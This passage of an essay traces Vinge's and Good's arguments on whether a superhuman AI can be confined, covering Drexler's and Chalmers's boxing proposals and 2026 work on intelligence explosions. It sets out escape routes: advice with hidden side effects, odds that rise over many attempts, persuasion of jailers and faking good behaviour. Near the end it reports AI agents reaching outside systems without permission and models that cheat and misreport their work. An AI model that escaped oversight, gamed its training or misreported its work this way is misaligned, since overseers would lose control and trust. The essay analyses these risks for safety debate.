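How much the extra thinking time helps depends on what the prisoner already knows. In chess both players can see the whole board, so someone with 2,700 years for each move would be very hard to beat, even though both sides get the same number of moves. In poker no amount of thought reveals the other player's cards. A prisoner that knows its jailers well is in roughly the chess player's position, but one that knows nothing about them has to learn from their replies, which arrive at the jailers' speed.

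Vinge's own figures cause another difficulty. He thought that a mind of this kind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time. At one message a day, it would have 21 messages in three weeks. He also thought that an unchanging mind would start to repeat itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, which would pass in a day or two of outside time for a mind running a million times faster than ours. It might therefore have time for only one or two exchanges before that happened.

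A slower prisoner would take longer, in the jailers' time, to wear out. If it thinks 10,000 times faster than they do, three thousand years of its time take more than three months of theirs, which is enough for over a hundred daily messages. If minds wear out in this way, the fastest one is not necessarily the hardest to confine.

### What the jailers have to do

Vinge's jailers free their prisoner by following its advice for their own reasons, without noticing in time that its release is a side effect. The prisoner doesn't have to persuade them to let it out, so they could free it even if they were completely determined never to. The machine in Good's 1970 paper gets around its power switch in much the same way.

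The argument requires the jailers to act on the machine's advice. If they ignore all of it, the machine's speed won't help it escape. But they presumably built the machine because they wanted its help, so they would probably follow at least some of its suggestions.

The captors also have to miss the side effect. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the result. If all the prisoner's answers were like this, people could check them without being nearly as clever or as fast as the prisoner.

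Experts can look for mistakes in advice on how to run an economy, but the only full test is to follow it and see what happens, and by then it may be too late. Drexler's proposal is therefore weakest where people can't fully check an answer before acting on it, as with war and pollution, which Barrat thinks were among the problems Good most wanted the machine to solve.

The risk of escape also grows with the number of attempts, so a risk that is acceptable for a few answers can become very large if people keep asking indefinitely. An obviously harmful suggestion would alert the jailers, but useful advice that they don't follow looks like any other unused suggestion, so the prisoner can try again. Suppose that each piece of advice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freeing it. The chance that it has escaped is about 1 percent after 100 pieces and about 63 percent after 10,000. These figures are rough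 because they assume that the attempts are independent and that the jailers never get better at checking.

### Would it want to leave?

Vinge told readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner. Most readers would want to get out, but a machine might not care. Drexler (2025), in the newsletter article *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, pointed out that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence. A wish for freedom could easily be something people wrongly expect of every intelligent system.

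Drexler (2018) writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that he had made a similar case in a talk. He argued that early discussions of advanced AI had to extrapolate from human thinking because the AI of the time was rudimentary, and he wanted people to use what they had since learned from real systems. Vinge's prisoner is an extreme example of this extrapolation, since it is a human being who thinks faster.

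But a machine that didn't mind confinement could still try to get out, because it could do its job better outside. Chalmers notes that many of the benefits of a machine more intelligent than any human may depend on giving it access to the Internet and to physical equipment. If its owners want a cure for a disease, a machine that shares this aim has a good reason to want a laboratory. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because a helpful machine may also think its owners are wrong to confine it.

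Chalmers also considers machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. He thinks they might be less risky, at least in the hands of a responsible controller, and a useful first step. But he doubts they would be a lasting solution, because somebody will probably build autonomous machines eventually, if only by emulating human brains.

Drexler does not seem to have answered Vinge's thought experiment directly, but he kept to his 1986 aim of safety that did not depend on the machine's good character. In a technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he explored strategies for "safe access to superintelligent problem-solving capabilities". Ten years later, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he asked how people could trust entities smarter than themselves, and answered that they didn't have to.

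If Drexler is right about the goals of AI systems, Vinge's prisoner is a poor model of a machine that answers a question and then stops, but a better model of one that pursues a goal over a long period and so has time to benefit from escaping.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner is only weakly superhuman, because it has a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity also requires a better kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to describe precisely, so he gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. Sped up a million times, it could live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but he doubted that it would gain any human insight in that time. He thought the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

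Vinge did not spell out why a strongly superhuman mind would be harder to confine, but the reason follows from his example. Jailers have some defences against a weakly superhuman prisoner. They could understand its plan if somebody explained it, and they can divide up the work of checking it. A million people do as many hours of thinking in a day as the prisoner does, although they can't combine those hours into one long train of thought. Extra jailers might not help against a strongly superhuman prisoner, just as no number of dogs could check a person's plan.

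The people confining a superhuman mind may also control its speed, since it can't run faster than their computers allow. Chalmers suggests slowing a worrying system down instead of switching it off. He thinks switching it off would be "a form of genocide" if the minds in it were conscious. A weakly superhuman mind that ran a million times more slowly would be an ordinary human mind. It would be much less dangerous, but it would lose the speed that made it useful. A strongly superhuman mind would still think better than a human, however slowly it ran.

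Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and he thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. Yet he used the weak kind to argue against confinement. This makes some sense, because if people can't confine a faster version of themselves, they have little hope of confining something that also thinks better.

However, the comparison assumes that the strongly superhuman mind would also want to leave. Readers can imagine the fast prisoner because its mind is human, and a human would want to leave. Vinge thought the two kinds of mind differed profoundly, so he could not safely assume that they would want the same things.

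### Built-in rules

Vinge's main objection to building rules into a superhuman mind was based on competition. His example of such rules was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid the robots in Asimov's stories to harm people and require them to obey orders. Vinge thought any rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine "clearly inferior" to one without them, and that people competing with one another would choose the more powerful and more dangerous machine.

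In a narrow sense, a machine without rules must be at least as able as the same machine with them, because it can do everything the restricted one can. But buyers want a machine that is useful to them, and rules can make it more useful. A bank doesn't lose customers by employing accountants who refuse to steal, and a train with good brakes can safely run faster than one without.

Rules put an owner at a disadvantage mainly when they forbid something that would benefit the owner at other people's expense. Releasing a superhuman mind could be such a case, because the owner would get the profits from a less restricted machine, while everyone would share the harm if it got out. Vinge's argument is therefore stronger for the most dangerous machines than for ordinary products.

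Chalmers agrees that financial, intellectual or military competition could lead people to ignore such constraints. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first. The same fear could tempt a government to relax the rules on a machine it already had.

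Vinge called Asimov's dream of machines governed by rules a wonderful one. He imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy every safe wish, "whatever that means", and still have 99.9 percent of its time free, because work that would fill all of a person's time would take only a thousandth of the machine's. The rules would also have to keep the machine from doing harm in its free time.

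Rules that halved this machine's ability would still leave it 500 times as capable as its owner. That would be more than enough for an owner with no rivals. The lost ability becomes a problem only when a competitor has a machine that is 1,000 times as capable as its owner.

Vinge thought that even if superhuman intelligences were willing slaves, people would live in a world they "never really understood", though it would be full of benevolent gods. Perfect rules would therefore have made the Singularity, in his sense, much happier without preventing it. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of the gods.

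Choosing the rules is difficult too. Chalmers points out that a machine designed to fulfil human values might do so by changing the values. It could make people want very little, so that they were easy to satisfy. The machine would then have followed its rule and still done something its builders would have hated.

Whether rules can hold a superhuman mind may depend on an old philosophical dispute. Chalmers contrasts David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could have any values, with Immanuel Kant, who thought some values were more rational than others. If Hume was right, a machine could keep the values its builders gave it however intelligent it became. If Kant was right, it might reject those values as irrational, but it might also turn out to be more moral than its builders. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, on which high intelligence alone would not make built-in rules fail,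 though the builders could still choose bad rules or install them badly.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that obeying the law matters more for machines than sharing human values. Chalmers replies that a machine much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. Its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Laws work among people partly because no one person is strong enough to ignore everybody else. Hanson's suggestion is therefore more convincing for a society of machines that can restrain one another than for a single dominant machine.

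### Chalmers on the leakproof singularity

Chalmers examined physical confinement in more detail than Vinge had. In his ideal, the "leakproof singularity", people create the machines inside a simulated world, make sure that nothing can get out, and study them before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. He concluded that this was "impossible, or at least pointless". A machine has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting, and some information leaks out as soon as anybody observes it.

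That rules out a perfectly sealed machine that people can also use. But a machine can let information out without escaping. Prisoners send information out when they write home, and their letters very rarely free anyone.

Chalmers argues that a leak could lead to an escape because of the abilities of AI++, his term for a mind far beyond any human one. He thinks it would understand human psychology well enough to work out which messages would get people to release it. Even a less advanced machine could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the people who would die in the next few days if they delayed its release. He writes that an AI++ will escape if it can communicate with people and wants to leave.

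Chalmers's jailers decide to release the machine, whereas Vinge's release it by accident. Good judgment about when to refuse a request would help the jailers resist persuasion, but it would do little against advice with a hidden side effect, because they would have to understand the advice to notice the effect.

Chalmers cites experiments on persuasion by Yudkowsky, in which one person plays the AI and tries to convince another to let it out. If the player succeeds, this suggests ordinary human skill is sometimes enough, though a guard in a game has far less to lose by giving in than a real one. We learn very little from a player's failure, because a superhuman AI would be much cleverer than any player.

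Chalmers adds that information going in is dangerous too. A machine that could read human texts could model much of human psychology, even if nobody talked to it. People who wanted a leakproof system would therefore have to tell it as little as possible about themselves. This would put the machine in the poker player's position, but it would make the machine much less useful. It couldn't cure human diseases without knowing about human bodies, or give advice on preventing a war without knowing about human societies. Chalmers thinks it might still learn something about its makers from the design of its world.

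He was more hopeful about the early stages. He thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe machines around or somewhat above the human level without giving them control. This would not be foolproof, but he considered it almost certainly safer than starting with machines that have physical bodies. The computer running the simulated world would also limit how far the machines inside could improve themselves, which he thought might not be a bad thing.

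METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had reached outside systems without permission during tests that year. The agents were not superhuman. The incidents are evidence of how carefully people build barriers today, but they can't show whether a careful barrier would hold a mind of the kind Vinge described.

Drexler wanted to confine the machine so that people could use its results while it stayed inside. Chalmers mainly wanted people to find out whether it was benign, after which they could gradually remove the barriers. Keeping the machine ignorant of people makes it less useful, but it could make Chalmers's test more reliable, because a machine that doesn't know it is being watched has less reason to fake good behavior. Vinge's thought experiment is a better objection to Drexler's plan than to Chalmers's, because the experiment depends on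 people taking the prisoner's advice.

### Is confinement "intrinsically impractical"?

Vinge wrote that confinement was "intrinsically impractical", which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. If he meant that every attempt must fail, his argument doesn't support that. A machine that nobody consults could stay confined indefinitely. One that answers only questions with checkable answers might stay confined for a long time and still do valuable work.

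Vinge was right if he meant that confining a superhuman intelligence always makes it less useful. Its advice helps the people confining it but also gives it a way to influence them, so they can't limit its influence without limiting its help. They can slow the machine down, keep it ignorant or refuse any advice they don't understand, but each precaution takes away some of that help. How much they lose depends on the machine and on what they ask it, and Vinge did not try to estimate that.

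Vinge used competition only to argue against built-in rules, but his argument against physical confinement depends on it just as much. Careful owners could accept a slower, less useful machine and keep it confined for as long as they liked, unless they had rivals who might beat them by acting on a machine's advice without checking it. His claim that people could not confine a superhuman mind therefore relies partly on the same assumption as his claim that they could not prevent one from being built.

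Vinge could have strengthened his case with another point from the 1993 paper. He expected the first superhuman mind to surprise even its makers, so they would have to confine every promising system in advance, without knowing which ones needed it. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the researchers who revive the Blight isolate their programs too late.

Confinement also suits only some of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Builders can at least try to isolate a new machine. But if a large network and its users together became superhumanly intelligent, the people meant to guard it might already be part of it. Confining people who had raised their own intelligence would mean imprisoning them, even though they might have done nothing wrong.

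## What happened to Good's argument after 1993?

After 1993, anyone with an Internet connection could read Good's paragraph, including the docility clause, in a free copy of Vinge's paper, but later writers still often quoted it without the clause. Good came to suspect that an ultraintelligent machine would cause human extinction instead of preventing it. He had expected one to be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge's range of dates runs to 2030, so it had not yet passed at the end of 2026.

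### How the paper spread

Vinge attached a notice to the paper that let anyone reproduce it for noncommercial purposes, as long as they copied the whole article and kept the notice. That winter, Whole Earth Review published a shortened version for readers who were unlikely to read a NASA conference volume. People also put copies on university and personal websites. One copy, filed as *vernor vinge on the singularity*, is on a website about magnetic resonance imaging, and another is on a document-sharing site.

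The notice was good for Good. Anyone who obeyed it had to reproduce his paragraph with the docility clause in place.

Kevin Kelly interviewed Vinge for Wired in 1995, and Elon University keeps a record of the interview. Vinge called his vision "very narrow". He said that if people made machines as smart as themselves, it was only a small leap to imagine that they would soon make, "or cause to be made", machines smarter than any human. That would end the human era, and things beyond it were "completely unknowable". In this version, the intelligence explosion is reduced to a single leap, and only the phrase "cause to be made" remains of Good's idea that machines would do the designing. Vinge mentions neither Good nor docility in the recorded passage.

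### Did later writers copy Good from Vinge?

The misprint "any any man" and the jump from Good's definition to his forecast would both appear in a copy of Vinge's quotation. A writer working from Good's chapter would have no reason to include the misprint and little reason to make the jump.

Robin Hanson is the best candidate for someone who quoted Good by way of Vinge. In 1998 he organised an online discussion of Vinge's idea, and his own contribution opens with a quotation from Good. It joins a sentence about the intelligence explosion to one about the odds of an ultraintelligent machine being built within the twentieth century, with an ellipsis between them. Vinge had joined the same two passages, and Hanson went on to describe Vinge's paper as an elaboration of Good's reasoning. Hanson very probably took the quotation from Vinge, though a reader of Good's chapter could have picked the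 same two sentences.

Barrat and History of Information both print "any man" correctly, but they could still have copied from Vinge, because a careful copyist would have corrected the misprint in his extract. Barrat had evidently seen more of the chapter than Vinge's extract, because he also quotes Good's reply to Bowden, which Vinge left out. The evidence that Good's words reached later writers through Vinge is therefore thin, with one probable case and no certain one.

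### The missing clause

Barrat complained in 2013 that people almost always drop the docility clause. The record is more mixed than that:

| Writer | Date | What happens to the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 1968 | Missing after "the last invention" |
| Vinge | 1993 | Quoted in full |
| Hanson | 1998 | Missing, along with the last invention |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Missing |
| Barrat | 2013 | Missing at first, then restored a few paragraphs later |
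| History of Information | Undated | Missing, with a full stop in its place |

Barrat put an ellipsis where he stopped quoting, but the History of Information entry has a full stop after "need ever make", where Good has a comma, so a reader can't tell that the sentence continues.

A reader who saw only the short version would conclude that Good promised an end to inventing, with no conditions, and that he had not thought about control. The title of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, puts Good's phrase next to one very like Vinge's. In that context, "final" suggests that nobody will be left to invent anything, whereas Good meant that people would no longer need to. The missing clause corrects both mistakes, because it shows that Good was describing a benefit and that he thought people might not get it.

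### Hanson's discussion

In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them before a two-week open debate in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were enthusiasts for future technology. Hanson says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited Good, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and Stent, among others, but none of these five commented. Good therefore passed up, or never noticed, a chance to answer Vinge's charge that he had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own argument.

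Much of the criticism was about the word "unknowable". Hanson thought the goldfish comparison failed because people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, so they should be able to understand a greater mind at least in outline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have any reason to steer towards a good one. He thought the values of the people who built a superintelligence would be a fair guide to what it did, unless they made a serious mistake.

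The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not send signals faster than light, for example, and there are problems that no computer can solve efficiently. This approach is sound, but in 1993 it would have left many questions open, including whether the machines would treat people well.

In the open debate, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) tried to reverse the animal comparison. Hal Finney wrote that a butterfly knows enough about people to keep away from them, and that lice and cockroaches have benefited from people without understanding them. People might likewise be able to predict the few things about superhuman minds that would affect them most. However, even a butterfly that avoids being caught this way can die if someone drains its meadow.

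Three years after using the phrase "completely unknowable", Vinge claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with most of its thinking done below awareness, as in human intuition. Such a creature would seem like a human being with extraordinarily good hunches. Hanson was mostly satisfied. The concession was large, because Vinge had described the Singularity in Omni as a barrier that nobody could see past, whereas "less understandable" is a matter of degree.

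Hanson and the philosopher Max More also doubted that the change would be fast. More expected a "surge", because even a very quick thinker would have to wait for experiments and would need money and other people's cooperation. Vinge expected a fast change because machines can run simulations faster than brains. Hanson replied that progress had sped up for a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney thought computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold of power, which could be true but would also explain away almost any lack of results.

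On 16 September Hanson gave up with the word "Uncle". He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come but would not elaborate on or defend them. This is slightly harsh, since Vinge had given a reason, though he never turned it into a rate of progress that anybody could check.

Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to dominate people. He argued that people and bacteria can both claim to rule the Earth because they mostly want different things. Vinge liked the comparison and imagined that the machines might prefer to live on a neutron star. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be left behind in human territory. The Blight, his "bottom feeder", is such a mind.

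Yudkowsky later became well known for warning against superintelligence, but at the time he strongly supported it and rejected anything like the docility clause. He argued that a superintelligence would be better than its makers at working out what was good, so they should not give it arbitrary goals or try to control it "except with truthful logic". Vinge was drawn to the essay but distrusted his reaction. He noted that many successful ideologies had been built on the claim that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not the claim was true.

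### Good changes his mind

Good last wrote about the subject in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, and published part of it in his book after Good's death.

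In the biography, Good recalled the first sentence of his 1965 chapter, which said that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that those were his words during the Cold War, and that he "now suspects" that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and added that "we are lemmings".

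This change was less sudden than Barrat suggests when he calls it a U-turn. Barrat had always thought of Good as an optimist, but Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1970 he had described a machine that gets round its off switch. Good's view of rivalry between nations changed much more. In 1962 he had supposed that American and Russian machines would simply join up, but by 1998 he thought that rivalry would rule out any chance of stopping.

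With the new word, Good's sentence makes extinction depend on building the machine early, so it sounds like advice to wait. He explains in his next remark why he thought nobody would take that advice.

Vinge had given the same reason in 1993, and Hanson's invitation suggests that Good may have heard of Vinge's idea, but nothing shows that Good got the reason from him. Good had lived through the nuclear arms race and could easily have reached the point by himself. The only evidence that he changed his mind is a single passage in a playful document, where he expressed it only as a suspicion.

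Good also wrote that people would probably build the "deus ex machina" in their own image. If he was right, there is less reason to share Vinge's hope that a designed mind might be kinder than an evolved one.

### What became of the two forecasts?

Good's forecast of better than even odds by 2000 failed. This alone is not very damaging, since events given a 60 percent chance should fail to happen four times in ten. But his earlier guess of 1978, with a range ending in about 1988, had failed too.

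Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and at the end of 2026 there are four years left. He also predicted that people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023. That prediction is harder to judge, because if somebody builds a superhuman machine by 2030 with methods that already existed in 2023, he could fairly claim to have been right.

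He was less certain than these dates suggest. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities for the Extropians mailing list and put a very fast transition first. The second possibility was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification only tied for third, although he had given it the most space in 1993.

Vinge described the second possibility with a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, and large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity.

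He also described signs to watch for. If programmers went on engineering their systems step by step, he would bet on Murphy's law preventing the Singularity. If they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods for their most powerful machines, the Singularity was probably on its way. Another sign of its approach would be that the best research groups no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

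The biological sign has largely appeared. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which developers train rather than program line by line. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on something similar, though he was wrong about the date. The sign about researchers has also begun to appear.

### The intelligence explosion in 2026

In September 2026, twenty-two researchers published a warning to governments. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Those from industry signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

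*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's chapter as its first reference, in the opening sentence and again in the conclusion. The main text does not cite or mention Vinge, and the paper uses Good's term throughout, not "the Singularity". It dates the chapter to 1966, as some library catalogues do, whereas Vinge's list has 1965. The different date is a small hint that Chan, Winter and colleagues did not get the reference from Vinge.

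Chan and colleagues also change the order of events. Good started with an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at everything, and the explosion followed. Chan and colleagues start with ordinary AI systems that take over more and more of the work of AI research. The explosion, which they define as years of progress compressed into months or less, could begin well before anyone has built an ultraintelligent machine, and could then produce one.

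They don't think an intelligence explosion has begun. In their view, the productivity gains from automated research have not reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The best systems can do research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. They also cheat, disobey instructions and misreport their own work. GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, so it is not ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

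Chan and colleagues think that if AI took over all the research, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, where the leading companies now employ thousands. As in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, progress would then accelerate only if a measure of the feedback, here called *r*, was greater than 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

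That condition is far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data, and long training runs or a shortage of computing power might still hinder an intelligence explosion. But people can at least measure *r*, and Hanson had asked Vinge for something measurable without getting it.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, went further in a series of lectures late in 2026. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects much faster gains within a year or two, and thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. If he is right, Vinge's forecast will come true with time to spare. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, and mention that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does in general. Vinge's window looks much more plausible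 now than Good's did in its last few years, though even well-informed forecasters can be wrong.

Docility also remains an unsolved problem. Christiano says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Good had counted on a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, but a machine trained this way might give whatever explanation scored best.

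Unlike Vinge, and Good in 1998, Chan and colleagues think people can intervene. They want governments to require reports on how much research AI is doing, limit how quickly capabilities may grow, and prepare ways to check that rival countries keep any agreement. They also propose testing some systems on isolated networks, a modest form of the confinement that Vinge thought impractical. In 1970 Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but in 2026 Chan and colleagues write that "we are not sufficiently prepared".
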